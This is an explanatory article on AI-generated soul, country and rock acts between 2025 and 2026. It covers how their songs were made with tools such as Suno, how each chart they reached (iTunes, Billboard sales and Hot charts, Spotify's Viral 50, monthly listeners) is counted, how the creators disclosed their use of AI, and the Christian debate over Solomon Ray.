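# Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose: two AI soul singers on the music charts, 2025–2026

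## How an AI song is made and what each chart counts

Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose are soul acts whose recordings appear to be computer-generated. Both became widely known between November 2025 and January 2026. Christopher Townsend, a Mississippi rapper who performs as Topher, created Solomon Ray, who reached No. 1 on Billboard's chart of gospel downloads in November 2025, according to Axios' *Synthetic soul* (2025). In January 2026, three Sienna Rose songs were on Spotify's US Viral 50, a list of songs that are spreading quickly. No human singer has been confirmed behind that name. The streaming service Deezer told the BBC that its software flags many of the act's albums and songs as computer-generated, according to FBC News' *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026).

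### From a text box to a named singer

A music generator turns a text description or a set of lyrics into a finished recording with vocals and instruments. Suno and Udio are the best known. A user might paste in lyrics and ask for slow gospel with a male lead and a choir in the chorus. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, tried both services with free accounts. She first asked for a Taylor Swift-style song about the sudden death of a political figure, and both services refused because the request named a real artist. When she asked instead for the style of a 35-year-old pop singer with a young, mostly female audience, each service produced two different songs within moments.

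Users normally generate more than one version of a song. The model's output is partly random, so the same words produce a different tune or delivery on each run, and much of the user's work is choosing among the results. Someone who likes the verse but not the chorus can regenerate only the chorus. Baptist News Global reported that Townsend regenerated each section until he had what he wanted. Every attempt uses credits, which cost money. The lyrics may come from the user, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or the generator itself. If a generator produced the singing and the instruments, the recording is an AI-generated song, even when a person wrote all the lyrics.

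The chosen version then needs mastering, the final adjustment of loudness and tone, which websites such as Landr do automatically. Next, a company called a distributor delivers the recording to download stores and streaming services. Independent musicians use the same distributors for songs they sang themselves. Releasing a song this way doesn't require a record company's approval or a studio booking.

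The generator learns to imitate gospel or neo-soul from existing music. In training, the software processes a very large number of recordings and adjusts its internal settings until it can produce sound with similar patterns. Tom Collins, who teaches music engineering at the University of Miami, told Tuquero that the technology resembles the kind behind ChatGPT. In June 2024, the major record companies sued Suno and Udio. Responding to one of the lawsuits, Suno stated in a court filing that it had trained its model on "tens of millions of recordings" and argued that this was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, in a deal for licensed AI music, but musicians remained unhappy about the music the models had already learned from. Generating songs this way also leaves artefacts, traces in the sound that listeners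 or software can sometimes detect.

Once the song is made, the creator turns it into an act by adding a name, a face and a biography, each of which can come from a different program. For Solomon Ray, ChatGPT listed possible names and an image generator made the pictures. The biography is a few lines on a streaming profile. Nothing technical ties the face to the voice or keeps either from changing. Sienna Rose began September 2025 as a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar, then became a brunette, and found an audience only as a Black woman singing R&B, according to Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50*.

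### What a download chart counts

News reports about the two acts drew on at least seven rankings and counts, and tended to treat a high place on any of them as roughly the same achievement. Some of these measures count people who bought a file. Others count plays, how fast plays are growing, or how many accounts heard an artist at least once.

Apple's iTunes Store sells songs and albums as downloads, and its charts rank them by recent purchases in one country, with separate lists for each genre. The lists update throughout the day, so a song can hold first place for an afternoon. Apple publishes the rankings but not the sales figures, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how many purchases a given place took. San Antonio Observer's *Another AI Music Debate* reported that Solomon Ray held the top two places on the Christian song list, along with the No. 1 Christian album. NewsNation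 called the album list the iTunes Top 100 Christian and gospel albums.

The iTunes charts are often confused with those of Apple Music, Apple's streaming service, which rank songs by plays. Both Axios and Baptist News Global placed Solomon Ray's No. 1 song on Apple Music, but the reports that name the chart more exactly point to iTunes, so the song was No. 1 in sales. The "worldwide" iTunes chart is also commonly misunderstood. Kworb's *Worldwide iTunes Song Chart* (2026) is a points table that an independent website compiles from songs' positions on the national charts. The points are not sales, and Apple does not award a "global iTunes No. 1". On July 1, 2026, Shakira and Burna Boy led the table with 17,048 points while their song stood tenth in the United States and seventh in Britain.

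Billboard, the American music trade magazine, publishes several weekly digital sales charts. One of them, Gospel Digital Song Sales, ranks gospel songs by paid downloads in the United States from all the stores that report their sales, including iTunes. The data company Luminate supplies the figures. According to Luminate's *Charts*, a chart week runs from Friday to the following Thursday. Billboard gives the chart a later date, so the one dated November 22, 2025 covers November 7 to 13. Streams and radio plays do not affect the ranking, and a purchase counts whether or not the buyer ever plays the song.

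Billboard's public chart pages show positions but not sales, so the best available guide to how many sales a genre No. 1 takes comes from country music. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, led Country Digital Song Sales. Taste of Country put the sales needed for that position at 3,000 copies, and the music blog Neon Music put them at about 2,500. At $1.29, a usual iTunes price for a current song, 3,000 copies cost $3,870. Taste of Country's writer remarked that anyone with a small line of credit could manage it. This doesn't show that anyone bought the No. 1 position, since a few thousand real fans buying the song would have produced the same result.

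The gospel figure is probably no higher than the country one, since country is the larger market. Indirect evidence comes from Solomon Ray's "Find Your Rest". When it first led the gospel list, it ranked only sixteenth on Billboard's all-genre download chart, even though most listeners stopped buying downloads years ago.

"Walk My Walk" also shows that a song can be No. 1 in sales without being among the most heard in its genre. While it led the country download chart, it was missing from the daily country streaming charts of both Spotify and Apple Music, according to a Time magazine passage quoted in The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*. Time attributed the No. 1 to how few people still buy digital songs, which means a few thousand purchases are enough. Most people now hear country music by streaming, and although the song had passed 3 million Spotify plays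 by late November, according to Baptist News Global, it did not come near the top there. It was the most downloaded country song in America, but many people wrongly understood the news to mean that it was the top country song.

### Charts that mix sales, streams and radio

With Hot Gospel Songs, Billboard tries to rank gospel songs by their overall popularity in a week. To combine activities such as purchases and radio plays, Luminate converts each into a common unit, which for songs is one sale. Top Gospel Albums works similarly, with one album sale as its unit, so an album can chart through streams or single-song downloads. The weights changed at the start of 2026, between Solomon Ray's breakthrough and Sienna Rose's. The table shows how much of each activity makes one unit, according to Luminate's *Equivalent weighting*.

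| Activity | "Hot" song charts, 2025 | "Hot" song charts, 2026 | Album charts, 2025 | Album charts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song downloads | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Album purchases | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Streams by paying subscribers | 125 | 100 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Streams with advertising | 375 | 250 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| Radio audience | 800 | 700 | – | – |

Individual charts may depart from these weights, so they give a sense of scale for the gospel lists and not an exact recipe. In 2025 terms, a song's total for the week was roughly

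units = downloads + (subscriber streams ÷ 125) + (advertising-supported streams ÷ 375) + (radio audience ÷ 800).

A hypothetical song with 3,000 downloads and nothing else earns 3,000 units, while one with 100 downloads and a million subscriber streams earns 8,100 units (100 from downloads and 8,000 from streams). The first song has thirty times the downloads, so it ranks higher on a digital sales chart, but it ranks well below the second on a "Hot" chart. A place on Hot Gospel Songs is therefore better evidence of a broad audience than a place on Gospel Digital Song Sales.

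Under the 2025 weights, 3,000 downloads counted as much as 375,000 subscriber streams, or more than 1.1 million ad-supported streams. In a genre with modest weekly streaming totals, a burst of purchases can therefore move a song far up the combined chart. For albums, 1,000 purchases of a short release counted as much as 1.25 million subscriber streams of its songs. Billboard's chart pages give no unit totals for either gospel list, so readers can't tell how much of a position came from buyers and how much from listeners.

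According to Luminate's *Methodology FAQs*, the company accepts streams only from logged-in users and caps how often one person's plays count. TikTok reports no data to Luminate, so a song used in thousands of short videos gains no chart units from them unless viewers go on to stream or buy it. YouTube plays counted towards the charts in 2025, did not count in 2026 and will count again from January 1, 2027. These changes and the new weights make it unsafe to compare a unit total from November 2025 with one from 2026.

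### The Viral 50 and monthly listeners

Sienna Rose's fame rested on two Spotify numbers, neither of which measures sales or total plays. According to Spotify, the Viral 50 ranked fifty songs using the recent rise in their plays, how often people shared them and how many people had newly discovered them. The global edition used data from all listeners, while a national edition, such as the one for the USA, used data from that country alone. A song could therefore be high on one and missing from the other, and reports that mention only "Spotify's Viral Top 50" do not specify the edition.

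HipHop-N-More's *Spotify Discontinues Viral Charts; Releases Statement* (2026) noted that Spotify never revealed the exact criteria for its viral charts, so a position on them can't be matched to a play count. The factors behind the rankings do imply that growth mattered more than size. A song that climbed within days from two thousand plays a day to sixty thousand could outrank a hit that had held steady at two million, although the hit would rank higher on Spotify's charts of the most played songs.

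Three songs in the Viral 50 can rank anywhere among its fifty places, so their presence doesn't mean that any of them reached number one on that chart or any other. Breaking Rust had done better two months earlier, when it held the top two places on the US edition, according to Holler's *The AI-Generated Artist Topping the Spotify and Billboard Charts* (2025). That same month, "Walk My Walk" could not be found on Spotify's daily country chart. Spotify closed its global and national viral charts in May 2026. Radio Facts' *Spotify Retires Viral Charts, Pushes Users to Viral Hits Playlist* reports that Spotify now points listeners to Viral Hits, a playlist with more than 8.3 million followers whose songs its editors choose.

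Monthly listeners, the figure at the top of every Spotify artist page, is the number of different accounts that played the artist at least once in the past 28 days. Hypebot's *How Spotify calculates monthly active users* explains that Spotify uses 28 days instead of a calendar month so that every count includes the same number of each day of the week. Somebody who heard one song in a playlist counts the same as a fan who played the whole catalogue every evening. For scale, Ed Sheeran once set a record with 69 million.

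Because the window moves forward every day, the figure can fall as fast as it rises, unlike a total of all plays, which never falls. The moving window also explains why reports from the same few weeks disagree. Consequence gave Sienna Rose 2.7 million monthly listeners, and TechRadar's *We think its vitally important to be transparent with listeners* gave 3.6 million. These figures could both have been correct on the day they were taken. According to RouteNote (2026), the count for the act's main profile had fallen to about 438,000 by September 2026.

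## The first AI acts to chart, June to November 2025

A monthly listener count also drew reporters to the first AI act to become widely known. The Velvet Sundown, a psychedelic rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 with two albums and had more than 400,000 monthly listeners in less than a month, according to Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown Rack Up Hundreds Of Thousands*. Its profile credited the band alone with writing, playing and producing the music. The band supposedly had four members, including a singer called Gabe Farrow and a guitarist called Lennie West, but it had given no interviews or concerts.

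Many people heard the band without looking for it. According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, Reddit users grew suspicious after finding the songs in Discover Weekly, the playlist Spotify's software assembles for each user. The National (2025) noted that the songs had also appeared on popular mood playlists.

On July 2, a man calling himself Andrew Frelon, who claimed to be an "adjunct" member, told Rolling Stone that the band had made its songs with Suno and that the project was an "art hoax". The band's official accounts first denied this and complained that someone was hijacking the band's identity, but on July 5 they confirmed that the music was AI-generated. Frelon had no connection with the band, according to Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*.

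The band's new Spotify biography called it "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners* reported. The biography still didn't name anyone. Spotify left the profile up, and the band released a third album on July 14. A Spotify spokesperson told NPR that the company does not police the tools artists use but penalises content that misleads listeners, according to Michigan Public (2025).

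The Velvet Sundown did not reach any Billboard chart. Its best-known song, "Dust on the Wind", was No. 1 on the Viral 50 in Sweden, Norway and the UK, according to the radio station Houston's Eagle. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that the band had about 6 million Spotify plays in five weeks, worth almost $24,000 in royalties. Yet Schomer (2026), using Luminate's data, reported in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* that the band's whole catalogue had only 4.39 million streams in the United States by late February 2026. Much of its audience was therefore abroad, where plays do not count towards Billboard's American charts.

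### Xania Monet

Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created Xania Monet, an R&B and gospel singer whose first songs came out in August 2025. Jones writes the lyrics and Suno produces the singing and the instruments. The act inspired Solomon Ray.

The Velvet Sundown had posed as a human band for a month, but most people learned that Monet involved AI when they first heard of her. In September, Billboard reported that Monet had signed with Hallwood Media and called the singer an AI artist in its headline. In early November, Jones spoke on CBS about her part in the act.

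Reports differ on what the $3 million Hallwood figure refers to. In his introduction to Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026), the company's chief executive called it a reported advance, money that a record company pays up front and recovers from later earnings. TechRound used the figure for the bidding war and described the deal itself only as multimillion-dollar, so the signed amount may have been different. Either way, the deal was a large bet on future growth. The songs had earned $52,000 in just over two months, according to TechRound, citing Billboard, and $3 million is nearly sixty times that amount.

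Another AI act, TaTa, had a record company behind it before Monet did. Stereogum's report on The Velvet Sundown mentions that the producer Timbaland had unveiled TaTa a few weeks earlier as the first signing to his own AI label, Stage Zero. Hallwood, however, had previously worked only with human artists. A Billboard reporter interviewed in Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* said that many people in the industry saw the Hallwood contract and Monet's rise on the gospel charts as a turning point.

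Monet also charted more broadly than most AI acts. "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs, and "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs, according to VICE. Both charts combine sales, streams and radio play. "Let Go, Let God" also reached No. 3 on the gospel download chart and No. 10 on the gospel streaming chart, so people were streaming it as well as buying it.

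"How Was I Supposed to Know?" then entered Adult R&B Airplay, which ranks songs by radio play, at No. 30 on the chart dated November 1. Billboard called Monet the first known AI artist with enough airplay to reach one of its radio charts, France reported for CNN in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*. That claim still stands, but only for known AI artists, since a station could have played an AI-generated song without anyone noticing. Radio play is harder to buy cheaply than a place on a download chart, because stations have to choose to air the song.

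Monet's music received modest airplay. Neon Music reported that the ticket seller SeatPick had counted almost 1,300 plays worldwide, 887 of them in the United States, including 103 on stations in Tallahassee and 82 on stations in Kansas City. The count doesn't measure how many people were listening, though SeatPick's chief executive suggested that millions might have heard the songs.

A broader claim about Monet was wrong. MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* called Monet the first AI artist to reach the Billboard charts, while allowing that others might have got there unnoticed. At least two had:

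- In 2023, "First Day Out", by a parody project called Trump the Don, reached No. 5 on Billboard's rap and R&B/hip-hop digital sales charts, according to FOX 29's *Walk My Walk*. The rapper Hi-Rez created the project and used AI to imitate Donald Trump's voice. A stricter definition of an AI act might exclude it, since a human rapper was behind the record.
- On the chart dated August 16, 2025, about a month before Monet's first chart entries, an act called ChildPets Galore entered Christian Digital Song Sales at No. 14. VICE, summarising a list that Billboard had published, reported that the song sold 1,000 downloads that week.

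Three more acts on that list charted in October. Unbound Music reached No. 10 on the rock download chart, and Enlly Blue reached No. 15. Both also appeared on Emerging Artists, a ranking of developing performers, as did Juno Skye, a contemporary Christian act. Billboard identified the acts by checking their songs with the detector that Deezer uses and by reading the creators' disclosures on streaming profiles. This method finds only acts that somebody thinks to check, so other AI acts may have charted too.

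### Breaking Rust and Cain Walker

The last act on Billboard's list was the country act Breaking Rust, whose "Walk My Walk" later led Country Digital Song Sales. The song entered the chart at No. 14, behind another Breaking Rust song at No. 5. "Walk My Walk" reached No. 1 a week later, on the chart dated November 8, and stayed there the following week.

By then a second AI act, Cain Walker, had joined it. On the chart dated November 15, Walker had songs at No. 3, No. 9 and No. 11, according to Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic*. AI acts held three of the top ten places. The highest-ranked human performer was Ella Langley, at No. 2 with "Choosin' Texas".

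The figure of 3,000 copies usually quoted for "Walk My Walk" is an estimate, according to Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025). Cain Walker's sales are even less certain. "Don't Tread On Me", at No. 3, must have sold fewer copies that week than the two songs above it, and the songs at No. 9 and No. 11 sold even fewer.

Saving Country Music argued that somebody had very likely bought the downloads to push the songs up the chart. It reasoned that few people still buy downloads and that those who do are unlikely to enjoy songs like these. This makes manipulation plausible, but the blog offered no purchase records. Breaking Rust's 2.4 million monthly listeners on November 14, reported in Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025), are some evidence against it. Jackson Dean, a human singer whose single was then climbing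 the country radio charts, had 1.6 million. But the blog suspected fake streams too, so the listener count doesn't rule out manipulation.

The blog also pointed out that news coverage of the No. 1 was bringing the song more plays and downloads. The coverage probably helped the song later, but it can't explain much of the first two weeks at the top, because those charts counted sales from October 24 to November 6 and most of the national coverage began afterwards.

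An AI act had already topped a Billboard sales chart seven weeks earlier, when Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" led R&B Digital Song Sales on the chart dated September 20. Breaking Rust was the first to do so in country music. In NPR's *Breaking Rust is a hot new country act on the Billboard charts* (2025), Aaron Ryan, an editor at the country site Whiskey Riff, said country fans often object even to pitch correction on vocals. This may be why Breaking Rust's No. 1 became a much bigger story than Monet's.

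Breaking Rust told its audience little about itself. Its online biography offered a slogan about "music for the fighters", and MusicRadar's *The no. 1 country song in the US right now is AI-generated* reported that it was unclear who or what was behind the project. The public learned about the use of AI around the start of November, mainly from Billboard and the press. By November 13, Billboard was marking both AI country acts on its chart as "virtual acts".

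Streaming services credit Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter and producer of "Walk My Walk". Ryan traced the name to Defbeatsai, an earlier AI country act with explicit lyrics, but could trace it no further. AP's *AI country hit 'Walk My Walk' built on Blanco Brown's sound* reported that a Defbeatsai Instagram page had promoted Echo, a music generator whose listed developer is Abraham Abushmais. He had co-written songs on a 2019 album by Blanco Brown, a Black country singer. Abushmais did not answer AP's request for comment, so his part in "Walk My Walk", if any, is unknown. Brown believed that the voice on the song copied his own, and he responded by recording a cover of it.

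Even less is known about Cain Walker. TechRound also linked that act to Taylor, but Schomer's report, published months later, named Taylor as the creator of Breaking Rust and left Cain Walker's creator unidentified. The link may be correct, but it needs better evidence.

Schomer noted that the first surges in streaming for acts like these coincided with upgrades to Suno. The September 2025 version improved vocals and song structure, and Breaking Rust's first songs appeared the following month. Schomer acknowledged that playlists and automatic recommendations might have driven the growth.

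### Did listeners leave once they knew?

In January 2026, Consequence predicted that Sienna Rose's listener count would fall as more people learned the singer was not human. It said the same had happened to The Velvet Sundown and Xania Monet, but gave no figures for either. The table lists the available counts alongside the date when each act's use of AI became public. Monet's listener count comes from The Needle Drop's *AI 'artist' Xania Monet debuts on multiple Billboard charts*, and the stream totals come from Schomer.

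| Act | AI origin public | Monthly listeners on Spotify | US streams to February 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | July 5, 2025 | Over 400,000 in its first month; nearly 1.5 million on July 26; 123,007 in Kapwing's later count | 4.39 million |
| Xania Monet | September 2025 | 1.2 million in early November | 117.24 million |
| Breaking Rust | Around November 1, 2025 | 2.4 million on November 14 | 71.33 million |
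| Cain Walker | By November 13, 2025 | 842,000 on November 14 | 40.50 million |

The Velvet Sundown had a little over a million listeners when it admitted using AI. The count kept rising for about three weeks and later fell by roughly 90%. The July 26 figure covers the previous 28 days, so it includes some people who heard the band before the admission, but the publicity evidently brought in more listeners than it drove away. The admission may have contributed to the later fall. The fall may equally have come from curiosity wearing off or from playlists dropping the songs, which also happens to human performers after a viral hit.

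The evidence suggests that Monet's streaming did not collapse quickly. TechRound's November report put the act's US streams at 44.4 million, and Schomer's total for late February was 117.24 million. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of play, but taken at face value, they mean that at least 60% of Monet's American streams came after the Hallwood story had made the act's use of AI public. Weekly plays could still have fallen from a peak during the winter, which a running total would not show.

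The two country acts became famous and became known as AI within the same few weeks, so there is no useful figure from before they were known as AI. But Breaking Rust kept an audience. Consequence noted in January that "Walk My Walk" had spent weeks on the Viral 50.

These audiences held up while the public's stated interest in AI music fell. Schomer asked Americans in surveys whether knowing that music was AI-generated would make them more or less interested in hearing it. In May 2025, the share who said less interested exceeded the share who said more interested by 13 percentage points. By November the gap was 20 points. Among the youngest listeners, it widened from 6 points to 16. Luminate did not ask people why they had changed their minds, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

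The surveys and the stream counts can both be right, because an act can succeed with a very small part of the public. Monet had 125 million audio streams worldwide in 2025, according to That Eric Alper's *Global Music Streams Hit 5.1 Trillion In 2025*, or about one in every 40,000 streams. Many listeners may also not have known that AI was involved. Most streaming services did not require creators to disclose it, so someone who had missed the headlines could easily have heard "Walk My Walk" in a playlist that winter without finding out.

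## Solomon Ray, October 2025 to spring 2026

Christopher Townsend had heard about Xania Monet and Timbaland's AI singer before he created Solomon Ray. He was already a working musician with a political following. Born in Kilmichael, Mississippi, in 1991, he spent six years in the US Air Force as a cryptologic language analyst and left in 2017. He became well known on TikTok in 2020 for conservative videos and had more than 620,000 followers there by October of that year.

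Townsend's best-known rap song, "The Patriot", came out in December 2020. He performed it at a Veterans for Trump rally near the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the day Donald Trump's supporters stormed the building. Spotify then removed the song, and Instagram barred him from broadcasting live. "The Patriot" still reached No. 1 on Billboard's chart of rap downloads. Townsend had topped a genre's digital sales chart in his own voice almost five years before Solomon Ray did, and he had seen how high a song could chart when a committed audience bought it. It is unknown whether any of the same people bought the gospel songs.

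### How Townsend made "Find Your Rest"

Townsend described his method to Steve Knopper in an interview that Billboard published on November 21, 2025. The idea came from a phone call with his sister, which left him feeling that "her heart was heavy". He took the theme from Matthew 11:28, the Bible verse where Jesus promises rest to the weary and burdened.

Baptist News Global's *Do you hear what I hear* quotes the interview at length. Townsend told ChatGPT that he wanted a gospel song with a choir, gave it lyrics and explained what he wanted for the hook, the song's repeated phrase. He revised the text until he liked how it flowed, then pasted it into Suno, which generated the singing and the instruments. Suno can also write lyrics, but he avoided using it for that because of copyright concerns. He regenerated every section until he was satisfied, and finished the recording on Landr.

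He used Artlist, an online service, to generate pictures of Solomon Ray walking or sitting on a truck. He had asked ChatGPT for names that were "biblically sound" and "unmistakably a Southern gentleman". He chose Solomon for the biblical king's wisdom and wealth, and Ray for sunshine. He made later releases quickly. He began the four-song Christmas EP (a short album) one evening, and by the next night he had mastered the songs, made the artwork and sent everything to his distributor, DistroKid.

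Some news reports gave Townsend less credit than he claimed. 98.3 FM The Word's *Forrest Frank Sounds Alarm on AI Christian Music* attributed even the lyrics entirely to AI, whereas Townsend said he co-wrote them with ChatGPT. He had an interest in stressing his own part, and without the drafts nobody else can tell how many of the words are his. Suno generated all of the sound.

### Three weeks on the Billboard charts

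Townsend released "Find Your Rest" on October 20, 2025, and the five-song EP *Faithful Soul* on November 7. The table shows the song's positions on the three most relevant Billboard charts.

| Chart date | Sales counted | Gospel Digital Song Sales | Hot Gospel Songs | Digital Song Sales, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 15 | October 31 to November 6 | 2 | 18 | Not on the chart |
| November 22 | November 7 to 13 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
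| November 29 | November 14 to 20 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The EP came out on the first day of the sales week in which the song rose to No. 1, so the new release probably helped. The public argument about Solomon Ray came too late to contribute. Forrest Frank, a popular Christian singer, posted the video that made the act a national story on November 19, six days after that sales week ended. In the following sales week, the video could have affected only the last two days.

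The first row also shows how much a song's rank can differ between the two gospel charts. "Find Your Rest" was the second most downloaded gospel song in the country, but ranked eighteenth once Billboard added streams and radio. Its later rise to No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs is the best evidence that it had a sizeable audience by gospel standards, though downloads probably accounted for much of that rise too. Under the weights used at the time, 2,000 downloads in a week would have counted as much as 250,000 subscriber streams. That is nearly a tenth of the plays claimed on the act's Instagram account for its whole catalogue by about November 20.

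The song never reached No. 1 on Hot Gospel Songs. Shortly before it entered the chart, "Rain Down", by the human singers Daniel Caesar and Sampha, led both that chart and the gospel streaming chart, according to Hallels' *Daniel Caesar and Sampha's "Rain Down" Soars to No. 1* (2025).

Even the biggest hits now sell few copies, so a song can rank eleventh among downloads of every genre without selling many. In March 2026 Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", then No. 1 on Billboard's main US chart, was selling about 6,000 copies a week, which Michigan Public called a solid number. "Find Your Rest" probably sold fewer in its best week, although the two figures come from different months.

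News reports gave three different versions of how many Solomon Ray songs were on Gospel Digital Song Sales. They fit two consecutive charts:

- **No. 1 and No. 5.** Complex's *AI Gospel Artist Solomon Ray Sparks Debate After Hitting No. 1* gave these positions, following a report that TheGrio published on November 19. The newest chart at that point was the one dated November 22.
- **No. 1 and No. 2.** Nightingale, in *Christian artists slam AI 'soul singer' after song hits top spot*, named "Find Your Rest" and "Goodbye Temptation". Primetimer gave the same two places around November 26, which points to the chart dated November 29.
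- **Four in the top ten.** American Songwriter's *Forrest Frank Speaks Out After AI-Generated Song Tops the Gospel Chart* listed the same two songs at No. 1 and No. 2, with "Jesus and My Coffee" at No. 5 and "I Got Faith" at No. 6. This is almost certainly the November 29 chart again, with all four songs counted instead of the top two.

### iTunes, listeners and later releases

The iTunes positions changed faster. On the afternoon of November 20, "Find Your Rest" and "Goodbye Temptation" were first and second among Christian and gospel songs, and *Faithful Soul* was the top album (Foley, 2025, *Forrest Frank speaks out as AI artist nabs top Christian album*). Two more songs from the EP were in the top 40. On the afternoon of November 24, the album was still first, but "Find Your Rest" had slipped to second, behind a song by Elevation Worship and Chandler Moore, and "Goodbye Temptation" had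 fallen to eighth (Foley, 2025, *Christian hip-hop artist responds to Forrest Frank's criticism of AI singer*). The album was down to No. 15 when American Songwriter wrote its report.

Solomon Ray's Instagram account described the simultaneous No. 1 song and album as a first for an AI artist in any genre, achieved "in under 21 days". Relevant's *The Top Christian Artist on iTunes Is AI* repeated both claims. The first may be true, but nobody keeps a complete list of AI acts to check it against. The second depends on when the count starts. The single had been on sale since October 20, about a month before the announcement, so the 21 days seem to run from October 28, when Townsend opened the act's YouTube channel.

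Solomon Ray was not the first AI gospel singer. Christianity Today reported that a company run by Marquis Boone announced one called J.C. in November 2021 and presented it as the first of its kind.

Solomon Ray had fewer Spotify listeners than the AI acts that had charted just before. Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025) reported that the act had more than 324,000 monthly listeners on November 21. At about the same time, the act's Instagram account claimed 360,000, along with 2.6 million streams and at least 63 radio plays, according to Jackson in *'AI Does Not Have the Holy Spirit'*. Even the higher listener figure was well under half of Cain Walker's count a week earlier and about a seventh of Breaking Rust's. Solomon Ray also had far fewer radio plays than Xania Monet, whose songs had been played almost 1,300 times.

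The audience kept growing for a while. Axios reported that by December the act had more than 7 million streams across all services, according to its Instagram account. If Townsend counted this total and the earlier one the same way, more than 60% of those plays came after about November 20, when news reports had already identified the act as AI. The Christmas EP may account for some of them.

Solomon Ray's new single, "Come to Me", led Gospel Digital Song Sales on the chart dated December 27 and reached No. 12 on Hot Gospel Songs a week later. By late March 2026, "Goodbye Temptation" and "Jesus and My Coffee" had also led the download chart, giving Solomon Ray four No. 1s on that chart. *Faithful Soul* reached No. 10 on Top Gospel Albums. Its sequel, *Faithful Soul, Pt. II*, came out on January 16, 2026, and reached No. 22.

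The next album, *Seated*, collected worship songs about the crucifixion. Hallels' *Solomon Ray is Releasing "Seated," Except He Isn't Real* (2026) announced it for Good Friday, April 3, and Apple Music lists a ten-song release with that date. A single with the same title did not reach the gospel charts.

Despite that decline, Billboard ranked "Find Your Rest" 22nd on its list of the year's Hot Gospel Songs at the end of November 2026. Billboard's chart year starts in the autumn, so the ranking includes the song's peak weeks. By then, Solomon Ray was no longer unusual on the download charts. Another AI act, Arthur Hayes, had reached No. 1 on iTunes in July with "Keep the Lamp On Lord", according to Showbiz411's *AI Archives*.

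### What Townsend disclosed, and where

In late November 2025, Solomon Ray's social media pages identified the voice as artificial. Christianity Today noted that the Facebook page had the description "AI Voice/Mississippi Soul", and Foley found the words "AI voice" on Instagram as well. The Instagram account also boasted about the technology, announcing in one post that Solomon Ray was "no longer 'the AI experiment'" but the biggest new voice in gospel. These reports date from November 20 and 21 and don't establish whether the descriptions were there from the beginning.

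The notice on the videos was less explicit. Instagram displayed "AI info" in small type under a performance of "Silent Night", in which a Black man in a maroon suit sings in front of Christmas lights. Viewers who tapped it learned that the account's owner had marked the video as AI, which could mean anything from retouching a photograph to generating entirely new content. The notice could therefore also have applied to an edited video of a real singer. One viewer asked in the comments whether the music was AI.

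Spotify did not tell users that Solomon Ray was AI-generated. The biography on his verified profile called him a "Mississippi-made soul singer carrying a Southern soul revival into the present". Townsend lives in Mississippi, but the singer in the biography did not exist. Christianity Today reported that Spotify had promised in September 2025 to strengthen protection against impersonation and scrutinize deceptive content more closely, but its rules still allowed creators to post AI-generated artists without identifying themselves.

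Townsend spoke publicly in an Instagram video on November 19, calling himself "the man behind the machine". Foley's later article dates the video to Thursday, November 20, but his earlier article, published that Thursday, and Christianity Today both date it to Wednesday. Townsend was replying to Frank, so the video came after *Faithful Soul* had reached No. 1 on iTunes. The description on at least one streaming service changed later, and by May 2026 Apple Music's biography opened with the words "An AI entity" and named Townsend as the creator.

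The name also caused confusion because a human Solomon Ray leads worship at Fresh Life Church in Kalispell, Montana. He has worked as a producer and session musician for well-known Christian artists including Chris Tomlin and Phil Wickham, and he too had just released an album and a Christmas single. In the week the AI act topped iTunes, friends began texting him about his sudden success. Some were joking, but others "thought it was really me", he told Christianity Today. They may have seen only the name on a chart, so their mistake doesn't show that the voice fooled them. Ray said he recognised the songs as AI as soon as he played them, because of something in the high frequencies of the vocals and a precision that seemed to him to involve no creative choices.

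### The religious objection

Frank objected to the songs because AI "does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it", not because of how they sounded. He found it strange for listeners to open their spirits to something that had none. Christians understand the Holy Spirit as God present and at work in believers. Many evangelicals hope to encounter God through worship music, and in Frank's view a performer with no spirit can't take part in that. He said he would not listen and asked his followers whether they would reject such music or champion it.

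Frank had a commercial interest in the answer because Solomon Ray was ahead of him on the charts and both had new Christmas music out. This may explain his timing, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

Townsend replied that the music was "inspired by a Christian" even if a Christian did not perform it, and he asked who he was to say what God would or would not use to reach people. He called himself an instrument. He argued that AI music was a matter of preference because nobody was citing Scripture to ban it, and he accused Frank of "gatekeeping rather than uplifting", according to Peacock in *AI Music Tops Christian iTunes Charts, Popular CCM Artists Respond*. One of Frank's commenters raised a similar point, asking whether it would change anything if a Spirit-filled Christian had used the software and chosen which lyrics to keep.

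Derek Minor, a Christian rapper and producer, made a better argument for this defence in a video on November 21. He said that non-Christians have helped write many songs that Christians love, and have played guitar, bass or drums on them. If God can use those recordings, he argued, the faith of each contributor can't be what matters. Minor thought listeners should judge an artist by the "fruit", a biblical term for the results of a person's work. Townsend claimed many such results, telling Axios that he had received thousands of messages from people the songs had comforted.

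Minor's examples weaken the idea that everything on a Christian record must come from a believer, but they are less useful for defending an act with no human singer. An unbelieving guitarist is still, in Christian terms, a person with a spirit, and the lead singer is usually a believer who means the words. So Frank could accept everything Minor said about session musicians and still object to Solomon Ray.

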